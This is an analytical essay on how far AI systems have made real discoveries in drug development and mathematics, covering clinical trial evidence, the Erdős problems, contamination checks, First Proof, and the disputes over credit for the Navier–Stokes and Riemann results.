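Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills patients within two to four years of diagnosis. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), used one AI program to search biological data for a protein worth blocking and another to design a molecule that would block it. Both programs are specialized, so the drug is a success for narrow AI.

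In the Phase IIa trial, 71 patients in China took either a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. The trial primarily tested safety, but it also measured forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. This rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest single daily dose and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in those on the placebo.

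Each group had only about 18 patients, so one person who changed by 500 millilitres would move a group's average by almost 30. The 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap, running from 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the drug and from −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo. The headline figure also comes from the best of three doses, and choosing the best result tends to exaggerate an effect. For comparison, a Phase III trial of nerandomilast, another drug for the same disease, had 1,177 patients and found that the drug reduced the decline by 68.8 millilitres (AJMC's *Nerandomilast Slows Lung Function Decline in Patients With IPF* (2025)).

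Rentosertib's side effects included rare cases of liver damage, diarrhoea and low potassium, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. Insilico Medicine announced in September 2026 that it had dosed the first patient in the Phase III trial, which will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks.

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has got further, but it is debatable whether AI designed it. In two Phase III trials, 71.4 and 69.2 per cent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 per cent on a placebo and about 30 per cent on an existing pill, apremilast (Pharmacally's *Takeda’s Oral TYK2 Inhibitor Zasocitinib Delivers Strong Phase 3 Results*). The trials enrolled 693 and 1,108 people (ChemXplore's *Takeda*). The placebo group matters because about one patient in eight would have looked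 like a success without the drug.

In a later trial against deucravacitinib, a rival pill that blocks the same enzyme, 36.5 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9 per cent on deucravacitinib. Stein Gold, the trial's principal investigator, discusses these results in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration is reviewing zasocitinib and should decide in mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026).

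An executive at Takeda, which owns zasocitinib, told Dermatology Times that AI had greatly increased the number of compounds researchers could design and screen. But the discovery paper's abstract, which RCSB PDB reproduces, credits "computational physics-based predictions". These calculate how tightly a molecule will bind to an enzyme from the forces between atoms, whereas a machine-learning model learns patterns from examples. Schrödinger's *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor* explains that it was difficult to block one enzyme without blocking three close relatives, because their binding sites are practically identical. Schrödinger, which sells the simulation software, also emphasizes physics in its account.

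In 2025, rentosertib's developers wrote in *AI Meets IPF* that no drug discovered with AI had yet passed clinical testing. Zasocitinib has since passed Phase III, so one now has if zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. On a stricter definition, rentosertib is the furthest along, but no large trial has yet shown that it works.

| Candidate | Software behind it | Best evidence so far | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
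| Ripasudil for macular degeneration | General-purpose language models | 1.75-fold or 7.5-fold increase in bead swallowing | Human cells in a dish |
| Rentosertib for lung fibrosis | Narrow AI | Lung capacity up 98.4 ml, against a fall of 20.3 ml on placebo, in a trial of 71 patients | Phase III under way |
| Zasocitinib for psoriasis | Mainly physics simulation | Clear or almost clear skin in about 70 per cent, against 11 to 13 per cent on placebo, in trials of 1,801 patients | Under review for approval |

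### The verification gap

AI has made it easy to propose a drug, a crystal or an explanation, but testing one still takes people, equipment and time. Ding and colleagues call the difference between what AI research systems can produce and what anyone can check the verification gap. They measured it in computational research, where checking should be easiest. Of 24 systems, 83 per cent had released their code, but only 38 per cent had released the records needed to reproduce a run, and only 38 per cent described any check that their results were new. The figure for novelty checks is less certain, because the people who classified the systems agreed less often about them.

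Nine of the systems could run a full research cycle on their own, using each result to choose the next step. An outside check confirmed the results within the cycle in only one of them, CAMEO, which used physical measurements of materials. CAMEO dates from 2020, before today's language-model agents. Experiments are slow, but they give a system information it could not have produced on its own.

More proposals do not help much if they are no better than the old ones. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 drugs, of which 10 would work. A laboratory test that passes 80 per cent of the drugs that work and 5 per cent of those that don't will produce 8 real hits and about 50 false ones. If the model proposes 10,000 drugs of the same quality, the laboratory has ten times as much work, and the same proportion of its hits are false. But if a better model proposes 1,000 drugs of which 100 would work, the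 same test produces 80 real hits and 45 false ones. AI can therefore save a lot of testing by making better proposals, but we can only find out whether they are better by testing a fair sample of them.

Insilico's timetable shows that AI leaves much of drug development untouched. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says the company has taken 9 to 18 months to go from starting a project to choosing a drug candidate. After that, he said, "you're moving with the speed of traffic". *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that the company identified rentosertib's target at the end of 2019, expects the first Phase III results in December 2029 and hopes for approval in September 2030.

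The whole process will take almost eleven years. If choosing the candidate took 18 months, an AI that did it instantly would shorten the process by only about 14 per cent. Much of the remaining time goes on finding patients and waiting. Recruiting 320 people at about 50 hospitals and clinics will take until November 2028, and the last of them must then take the drug or the placebo for a year before anyone can measure the result.

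## Was the answer really new?

A proof that passes every check may repeat one that somebody published fifty years ago. When people say that an AI "found" an answer, they can mean any of four things:

| What the AI did | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|
| Found a published answer | The model cites a paper, and the answer is in it |
| Rediscovered an answer | The model produces its own argument, but somebody had already reached the same result |
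| Adapted a known method | No earlier answer turns up, but specialists recognize the method from similar results |
| Produced a new idea | The approach surprises specialists, and they go on to use it on other problems |

It is hard to tell from a model's output whether the model worked out an old answer or reproduced it from its training data, since it can repeat an argument without citing the source. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, treat contamination as a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces a solution from the literature. Towards the other, it combines known results in ways that can amount to real research. They warn that placing a solution on this spectrum can take experts a lot of time, because even a famous problem may need only a small, overlooked change to an existing method.

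### The ten Erdős problems of October 2025

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, launched the website Erdős Problems in 2023 to track the questions Paul Erdős had left in more than 1,500 papers. Bloom marks a problem "open" if he doesn't know of a solution. In a disclaimer under each open problem, he writes that the label "reflects the current belief of the owner of this website" and asks readers to search the literature before putting much effort into the problem. In his answers to common questions, he also tells readers not to assume that an "unsolved" problem is in fact unsolved.

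In 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney gave one of these problems to ChatGPT, which found a paper containing the answer. According to Scientific American, he then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave to work for OpenAI. Together they used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

Sellke's October announcement accurately described the ten problems as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

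"Found solutions" could just about mean "located papers", but "previously unsolved" was false. Bloom replied publicly that the post was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found references that he personally had not known about. His website listed a problem as "open" if he did not know of a solution, so the claim could be refuted without checking a proof. Weil deleted the post.

The search was still useful. A keyword search can easily miss a solution whose author used different terms, mentioned it only in passing or didn't know that Erdős had asked the question. A language model can recognize the same question in different words. By Tao's count, AI tools helped move about 100 problems to "solved" in the months after October, and Scientific American attributes most of this to literature searches. Bloom had hoped from the start that clearing up the obscure problems would leave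 "a core of interesting, difficult problems", according to his blog post, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

### Three later Erdős problems

On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student at the University of Cambridge, posted a proof of Erdős Problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of whole numbers. He and his friend Liam Price had obtained it from a language model, and they believed this was the first Erdős problem that a model had solved by itself before any human. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was the second time this had happened to him, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

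This time the model produced an argument, rather than a reference as in the ten October cases. It is unclear from the published account whether the model worked the argument out or absorbed it from the 1977 paper.

By 4 January, Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, about when certain numbers are divisible by others. Nobody could find an earlier proof this time. But Tao noted that people had already proved similar results in similar ways, so the proof adapted a known method. Adamczewski and Bloom say the same of many Erdős problems that AI has solved.

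The solution to Problem 1196 is a better candidate for a new idea. The problem concerns the possible size of sets such as {2, 5, 9, 21}, in which no number divides another. Price got the solution from ChatGPT in spring 2026, and Nature (2026) reports that its strategy, unlike those of other AI-generated solutions, surprised specialists.

Surprise is weak evidence by itself, because it depends on which specialists one asks, but it is stronger evidence if they then use the idea. Shortly after OpenAI's model refuted the unit distance conjecture, four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques on another of Erdős's conjectures. This conjecture is roughly that, for any set of numbers, either adding its members to each other or multiplying them must produce a great many different results. The mathematicians found sets of real numbers for which the counts of different sums and products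 both grow more slowly than expected. The conjecture remains open for whole numbers, according to Quanta Magazine.

### What the database and the tracker count

*Erdős problems in the AI era* (Willems, 2026) reports that Bloom's database listed 1,221 problems on 17 October 2026. Of these, 336 had been proved, 139 disproved and 101 settled in some other way, for a total of 576 resolved problems (47.2 per cent). Lean had checked solutions to 313 of the resolved problems. The remaining 645 problems were unresolved, although a few had a special status, such as being independent of the usual axioms of mathematics.

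Since the first snapshot, the number of resolved problems had risen by 224, and their share had risen from 35.5 per cent. The number of unresolved problems had still gone up, from 640 to 645, because the database had grown by 229 problems. AI can't be credited with all 224, because people solved some of them and others changed status when somebody found an old paper. Even before the site had a comment section, 111 problems moved from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, some of them because an old paper turned up.

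A problem may also still be labelled "open" because its solution is too recent to have been recorded. Willems recorded only one change to "resolved" in the 38 days before 17 October, although OpenAI had released its large collection of proofs on 6 October. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the web page for a benchmark of 68 especially difficult and interesting conjectures that Bloom selected, lists 17 of them as solved by 29 October, many by proofs in that collection. Weil had overestimated AI a year earlier by taking the database literally, but anyone who did the same in mid-October would have underestimated it.

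Tao's tracker is a separate page that records what AI contributed to each problem. According to *AI and Math State of the Art*, a set of slides from June 2026, the tracker distinguishes work that AI did alone, alongside existing literature, by building on that literature, or together with people. It lists supporting roles such as literature search and formalization separately, and separates full solutions from partial results and incorrect proofs. These categories make it harder to present a literature search as a discovery. Tao cautions that literature reviews are often incomplete, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*. An entry may therefore move to a category that credits AI with less when somebody finds an older proof.

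### Google's AI co-scientist and the phage tails

Biology has a well-known case of the same kind. Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. Many have a protein shell, or capsid, that holds their DNA, and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs (capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands) are found in bacterial chromosomes and spread in a similar way, using capsids they make themselves and tails from phages. How they spread matters because they also carry genes that make bacteria more dangerous or resistant to antibiotics.

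A phage's tail usually fits only certain bacteria, yet cf-PICIs are found in many species. A team including the microbiologists José Penadés and Tiago Costa had spent years working out why. They found that cf-PICIs can use tails from many kinds of phage, which lets them enter many kinds of bacteria.

Before publishing this finding, they put the question to Google's AI co-scientist, in which several agents built on the Gemini model propose, criticize and improve hypotheses. The system took two days, and its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding, according to *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025). *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, said the hypothesis had "since been demonstrated experimentally", but the experiments were done before the system produced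 it.

The system could not have read the unpublished finding, but it had received a related paper that the team published in 2023. That paper already explained that cf-PICIs take tails from phages. At the time, the researchers thought cf-PICIs could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that cf-PICIs could also pick up tails floating outside the cell. Penadés told New Scientist that "everything was already published, but in different bits."

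The system may have worked out that the assumption holding the researchers back was unnecessary, or it may simply not have taken that assumption into account. Either would have led to the same hypothesis. Google's later paper, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, says that the system had "only minimal background information", but "minimal" is an understatement if that information included the 2023 paper.

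The system therefore rediscovered the answer by putting together published pieces. It ranked the right hypothesis first among five, which suggests more than a lucky guess, but if one of the five was bound to be right, a random ranking would have put it first one time in five.

Penadés said that the other four hypotheses also made sense, and that his team had started working on one they had never considered. In *Sparks of original thought*, a forum discussion of the case, one participant asks whether that hypothesis proves original thought. The hypothesis is only a plausible suggestion so far. If experiments confirmed it, it would be much better evidence of original thought than the match, because researchers who don't know an answer can't hint at it in their question.

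### Guarding against contamination

Tao (2026) complains in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that people who announce AI results often don't disclose how much of the solution was already in the literature. One remedy is to use problems whose solutions have never been online, as the First Proof project does, so that a model can't find the full answer. But the co-scientist case shows that most of an answer can be in print even when the full answer is not.

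Another method uses a model's training cut-off, the date after which its training data contains nothing new. If a solution first appeared after that date, the model cannot have learned it in training. All 68 conjectures in Epoch AI's benchmark were open in August 2026. As of late October, the latest published cut-off among the models Epoch AI had tested was June 2026, earlier than any of the solutions. The models also have no internet access, so they cannot look up a recent proof. They get an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, none later than 2022. Anyone who tests a future model can leave out the conjectures solved before its cut-off.

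Even with a cut-off date, the answer may already be in a forgotten paper. Erdős, for example, published his answer to Problem 333 decades before anyone trained a language model. The risk is lower for Epoch AI's benchmark because specialists have studied most of its problems closely for decades and would probably have found an old solution.

Checking whether the answer to an obscure problem is new requires a literature audit, in which people look for earlier versions of the answer after the model has produced it. An audit can show that a result is old but cannot fully establish that it is new, which is why Tao said that the solution to Problem 728 was new only to the best of the community's knowledge. AI has made audits much easier. Before announcing a solution, a company can have a model with web access look for an earlier one, as Sawhney did. In October 2025, OpenAI's staff in effect ran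 a good audit but announced the earlier solutions it found as discoveries.

Finding an older proof doesn't show that the model copied it. The full record of the model's work can help tell whether it did. If the record shows several failed approaches, followed by gradual repair of the one that worked, the model probably worked out the answer. If a finished proof appears at once, with the same unusual steps as the old paper, memory is a more likely explanation. Epoch AI publishes such records for some of the problems its own runs have solved.

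### Do models only recombine known material?

Some critics make a broader objection that no audit could settle. They accept that a result appears nowhere in the literature, but argue that the model has only rearranged what people had already written.

In *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, Gangloff (2026) gives a careful version of this argument, distinguishing the search for an object of a known kind from the invention of a new kind of object. By 1824 Niels Abel had shown that no formula using only arithmetic and roots solves every equation of the fifth degree. Some of these equations can be solved that way, but nobody knew what set them apart. Évariste Galois answered this with an idea that no list of solved equations would have contained. He associated each equation with a group of permutations of its solutions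 and showed that the structure of the group determines whether such a formula exists.

Similarly, before anyone could prove theorems about computers, Alan Turing had to see that a clerk following a rulebook could be treated as a mathematical object. Gangloff argues that if today's models only recombine and search through existing building blocks, they cannot, even in principle, make inventions like these, however long they run.

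He calls his account of how the models work a conjecture based on a pattern. Part of that pattern was that nearly all the best-known results from systems like FunSearch were constructions, such as a larger set or a faster algorithm.

That pattern looked stronger when Gangloff wrote in August 2026 than it does now. In November, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis and the lower bound for matrix multiplication, two general statements that no single construction could have established. These proofs don't refute Gangloff, because one can prove a general statement without inventing a new concept, and mathematicians don't yet understand the Riemann proof well enough to say whether it contains a new concept.

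Human mathematicians also recombine known material most of the time. Roman Sauer gave an example from his own work in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of responses to OpenAI's October release. He cited a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. One of his is to replace a manifold, a space that looks flat close up, with a many-layered object, using a construction from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long periods. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun about a kind of curvature, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work.

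Sauer found his trick and both papers in OpenAI's solutions to problems 207 and 335 on its list, two problems that he thinks "could not be farther apart". He still called the solutions "deeply creative" and said he was stunned.

Sauer published this reaction within two days of the release, but few people are better placed to judge how hard it was to see that the trick would work there. If he had solved the two problems in the same way, nobody would have said that he had merely recombined known material, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss the model's solutions on that ground. But his account doesn't show that a model could do what Galois did, which is also rare among human mathematicians.

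Recombination also raises a question of credit. In the same collection, Henry Wilton objected that OpenAI's models had learned to reason from work that mathematicians had made available for free. That complaint can be fair even if every solution is new.

Withholding the known material from an AI would be one direct test of the objection. *From Solvers to Research*, a 2026 survey of AI and formal mathematics, describes Peter Sarnak's proposed "AlphaZero Test", which shares its name with a DeepMind program that learned chess from the rules alone. A theorem prover would receive only an elementary statement of the Ramanujan conjecture, which limits how fast a certain sequence of whole numbers can grow, and would have to decide whether it is true without outside data or theory. Success would be very strong evidence against the objection, but failure would show much less because no human has passed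 this test either. Pierre Deligne completed the proof in 1974 using geometry that Alexander Grothendieck and others had spent many years developing.

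## How much of the work was the machine's own?

Mathematicians credit Pierre Deligne with proving the Ramanujan conjecture although he relied on other people's geometry, because building on published work is a normal part of research. The credit would be harder to divide if somebody had sat beside him, suggesting what to try next. With AI results somebody often has, and people can contribute at several stages:

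| Stage | Example of a human contribution |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Akhil Mathew suggested the Jacobian conjecture |
| Supplying a method or background | Biologists gave Google's co-scientist their own 2023 paper, which contained much of the answer |
| Steering | Xiao Ma told ChatGPT that a disproof of the unit distance conjecture existed |
| Discarding bad attempts | Three mathematicians picked one elegant proof out of many bad ones |
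| Checking | Khanna, Putterman and Song verified the algorithm for minimum spanning trees |
| Writing up | Andreas Thom made the construction of a non-sofic hyperbolic group readable |

These human contributions do not all deserve the same credit. Someone who writes up a proof the machine found deserves little of the credit, but someone who names the right method may deserve most of it. Discarding bad attempts is easy to underrate, because an expert who rejects 20 proofs and accepts the 21st has done part of the search without suggesting any mathematics. If the proof checker Lean rejects the 20 instead, no person has done that part of the search.

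### Scales of autonomy

Google DeepMind's *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026) rates AI-assisted results separately for autonomy and significance. The autonomy levels are H for mainly human work, C for collaboration, and A for essentially autonomous work. Significance runs from 0, for negligible novelty, to 4, for a landmark breakthrough. The paper also proposes that researchers publish a record of the exchanges between people and the AI that led to the result; without one, readers have only the researchers' own judgment of how autonomous the AI was.

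Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, set a much higher bar. They already expect AI to settle problems that people pose, and ask what an agent would need to do mathematics without being told what to work on. Their ten criteria are that the agent:

1. works in a language that can express new theorems, proofs and concepts;
2. produces proofs that others can verify;
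3. can tell whether a theorem is new, meaning hard to derive from what it already knows;
4. proposes theorems and proves them;
5. proposes new definitions and concepts;
6. selects a few of its proposals as discoveries;
7. gives reasons for its selection;
8. can produce a research programme as well as a proof;
9. makes selections that hold up by independent standards, such as human judgement;
10. keeps making discoveries when it adds its results to its knowledge and starts again.

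An agent could meet all ten criteria by rediscovering known mathematics, as long as the results went beyond its own starting knowledge. The best-known results of 2026 are mostly evidence for the second criterion, because people chose the problems. Fifty years earlier, Lenat's AM came closer to meeting some of the others, since it invented its own concepts and ranked them by interest. But it proved nothing and eventually ran out of discoveries. A system's autonomy doesn't determine the importance of its results, since a system that follows instructions can still settle a famous problem.

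### First Proof

Companies rarely publish enough to show exactly what people contributed to a result. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tries to control the human contribution in advance. Its problems are small theorems that mathematicians have recently proved but not published. The rules forbid people from giving the system mathematical ideas or prodding it towards a solution.

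Eleven mathematicians released the first ten problems on 5 February 2026, with a deadline about a week later. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organizers, explained that her own problem had taken her and a coauthor longer than that. People without AI were therefore unlikely to solve the problems in time, according to Howlett (2026), in *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*

Howlett (2026) reports in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that AI models wrote a confident proof for every problem in the organizers' own trials. Only two of the proofs were correct, and a nearly identical version of one already existed. A sketch of Fields Medallist Martin Hairer's proof had also leaked because he overlooked it in an archived copy of his website, but the models could not fill in its gaps.

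OpenAI entered its newest in-house models, which worked on the ten problems for a week with "expert feedback" from mathematicians. The company believed that six of its ten solutions were probably correct, but outsiders soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of them. Because of that feedback, even six correct solutions would not have shown what the models could do alone. Williams asked, "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?" Barkeshli and colleagues write that AI systems solved most of the ten problems autonomously, but the organizers list autonomy in that batch as "not verified".

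For the second batch, the organizers ran every test themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how they chose ten problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. They first gave the candidate problems to several leading models for up to 30 minutes, and none of the models solved any of the final ten. The contributors agreed not to discuss their problems with an AI system unless its provider kept no data.

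The four systems that took part were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that academic teams had written to coordinate publicly available models. Each system received all ten problems at once on a fresh rented computer and had 24 hours to return its answers, with no further human input. The organizers then gave the solutions random animal names and sent each to two or three expert referees, who did not know which system had written it.

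For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor corrections. Two more had a solution that might have worked after substantial repairs. No system solved the remaining problem, in metric geometry, although Larry Guth had needed only about two weeks of part-time work to solve it. But one system solved a problem about random processes that had taken three specialists four or five weeks, using a different approach that impressed the referees.

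Another problem shows how a correct answer may make the machine's contribution look larger than it was. Richard Schwartz had adapted the problem from his proof of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands, which he had worked on intermittently for about four years. Before the test, he wrote that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the new version fairly quickly, but that he would be "wildly impressed" by a solution that did not resemble his own. Three systems solved it, all by translating his proof. Several of the solutions copied his terminology and labels without citing him.

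Abouzaid and colleagues call autonomy in the second batch "near-guaranteed", but this applies only between receiving a problem and returning an answer. People chose the problems and knew that each had a short proof. Some questions included the answer. For Schwartz's problem, the systems had to prove that a certain quantity was √3, which is easier than discovering the number. The academic teams had also put some of their own expertise into the harnesses, which could produce better mathematics than the underlying models alone.

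### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's September proof follows a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had developed without AI. Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation pioneered techniques that needed no computer, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The dominant method was to simulate a promising flow on a computer and then account for every possible error.

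The strategy builds a flow in infinitely many layers. *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (Tao, 2026) describes each layer as a small correction with finer ripples than the one before. A correction that almost satisfies the equations, given the flow so far, needs only a tiny outside push. The aim is for the speeds to grow without limit while the pushes add up to a smooth force.

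The hard part is keeping the total force smooth. As an invented example, suppose that layer k has ripples 2^k times as fine as the original flow and needs an extra force of size 1/8^k. These forces add up to 1/7. But a smooth force must also have a finite rate of change, that rate must have a finite rate of change, and so on. Taking each rate of change multiplies the contribution of layer k by about 2^k. After three such steps, every layer contributes about 1, so the total need not be finite. Extra forces of size 1/2^(k²) would avoid the problem, because they shrink faster than any fixed number of steps can enlarge them.

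By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had produced a blowup in a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but they used a force that was not smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up their approach about a year before OpenAI's announcement. He worked with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who collaborated in a personal capacity, and they used several companies' language models. Scientific American reports that progress was slow until 15 August 2026, when they obtained a blowup in the Euler equations with a smooth force.

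OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of its effort. On 1 September its staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and they set agents to work on all the open ones. They gave separate groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, including those that allow an outside force, as well as some easier problems. About 100 agents solved one of the easier problems in roughly 50 hours by showing that the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force.

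The staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They switched the agents to a newer version of the model during the effort, and used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version.

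By this account, the staff supplied no fluid mechanics of their own, but they decided what to attempt, which intermediate result to build on and when to share ideas. On DeepMind's scale, the proof would rate an A if only the mathematical content counts, and closer to a C if the staff's decisions count too.

Buckmaster disputes how the effort began, saying that OpenAI started work after news of his progress with Alpöge had reached it. He considered the proof's use of an outside force "a bright red flag" when he heard about it, because he knew of almost nobody else taking that approach. The pair had been putting their drafts into Codex throughout the project. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions but got no answer.

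Buckmaster also says that OpenAI at first told him the model had been given only the problem statement, and that he didn't learn until the call that a whole team had been working on the problem. He alleges that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's mathematics research, twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author. But Buckmaster wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data, and that he was not accusing anyone. He has called for an independent investigation.

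OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, and Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". The company says it offered to publish at the same time as the pair and recognize their priority, because it believed they had also solved Navier–Stokes. It credits them with the Euler result that uses an outside force.

OpenAI first said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, but thought this unlikely. The next day it said it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. Those two months include the breakthrough of 15 August but not the earlier months of the collaboration. Outsiders cannot test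 either statement without OpenAI's records.

The similarity between the two approaches is weak evidence of a leak. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, whereas Bubeck said that the company's Euler proof was totally different. But the agents could have arrived at the same approach without seeing anybody's drafts, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method, the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and the official problem statement includes the version with an outside force.

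OpenAI acknowledges that the rumour influenced it. The rumour gave staff a reason to try the Millennium Prize problems that week, although Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved Navier–Stokes. Bubeck estimates that the effort cost several million dollars. Terence Tao fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas if a rumour can set off an effort on this scale. Voss (2026), in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that 25 Fields Medallists signed an open letter accusing AI companies of putting speed ahead of verification, attribution and the sharing of understanding.

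Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. They deserve the main credit for the strategy, whatever happened to Buckmaster's drafts. But OpenAI's agents found a way to make the force smooth, which Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had not done.

### Claude's two Riemann results

METR's August survey of discoveries quotes the prompt behind what it calls "Anthropic's Riemann result". Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. This result is separate from the proof of the hypothesis, which came three months later, but readers now could easily assume that Sumner's prompt produced the proof.

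Before August, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 per cent of the relevant zeros of the zeta function lie on the line where the Riemann hypothesis places all of them. Claude raised that minimum to 67.2 per cent. Scientific American stressed at the time, in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved.

According to Anthropic, Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's arguments. The new bound came from combining two recent lines of research with a paper Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. The subagents also downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had already found the bound.

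Sumner's messages along the way contained no mathematics and were mostly variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Anthropic thinks they helped, because Claude's early output was sceptical about making progress. First Proof's ban on prodding would probably rule them out. METR warns that generic prompts can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the result. Here, two of Anthropic's mathematicians studied the result, two outside specialists examined the paper, and an employee worked with Claude on a Lean version.

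Alpöge, a number theorist, was involved in the November proof of the hypothesis from the start. The four-page note he published with the code describes the argument only in fragments. According to Maier, the note traces the argument to Stepanov's method, which mathematicians had used to prove a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems.

Stepanov's method gives an upper limit on the number of solutions an equation can have. It constructs a polynomial that has every solution as a repeated zero, just as (x − 2)³ has 2 as a zero three times. A polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree, counting repeats. If a polynomial of degree 1,000 has every solution as a zero ten times, there are at most 100 solutions.

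It was not clear what a repeated zero would mean for the ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of using a long chain of theta lifts to imitate the repetition. A theta lift turns a highly symmetric function associated with one group into a function associated with another.

This division of credit rests on Alpöge's word. As an Anthropic employee he has a reason to praise Claude, but few mathematicians who had found the main idea in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would credit it to someone else. He also admits that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument, so it is hard to see how he could have supplied them himself, although he may have steered Claude towards them.

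Torres summarizes a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The timeline in Alpöge's note covers only 6 October to 16 November, so the months presumably include earlier attempts. People can give little guidance in a single prompt, though they can still choose the problems and which answers to publish. Most of OpenAI's October results therefore probably involved less human guidance than the Riemann proof, which is far more famous than any of them.

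### Would people have solved the problems anyway?

King's test is whether a discovery would have happened without the AI. Even a search engine can pass this test, so it also helps to ask whether the model would have solved the problem for people without expertise.

People had already solved all the First Proof problems. Someone with no mathematical training could have started the second batch of tests, but could not have told which of the 39 resulting solutions were correct. Contestants in the first batch had the same difficulty when they worked outside their own fields.

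Sumner's case is stronger. The ingredients of the August result had all been published, and a specialist might eventually have combined them, but none had. Sumner contributed persistence and access to an unreleased model. A Lean proof also reduces, but does not remove, the need for expert judgement.

For Navier–Stokes, the answer depends on whether we imagine people working without OpenAI's system or without any AI. Without OpenAI's system, the solution would probably have come only a little later. The day before OpenAI announced its result, Tao wrote that Buckmaster and Alpöge's method was very likely to extend to Navier–Stokes. But Buckmaster and Alpöge also relied heavily on AI. Without any AI, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa might have solved the problem themselves, but nobody can say when.

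OpenAI's staff didn't need to be experts on fluids to see that their agents had solved the Euler problem. But somebody had to know that solving it was a useful step toward Navier–Stokes, and the company employs mathematicians who would know this.

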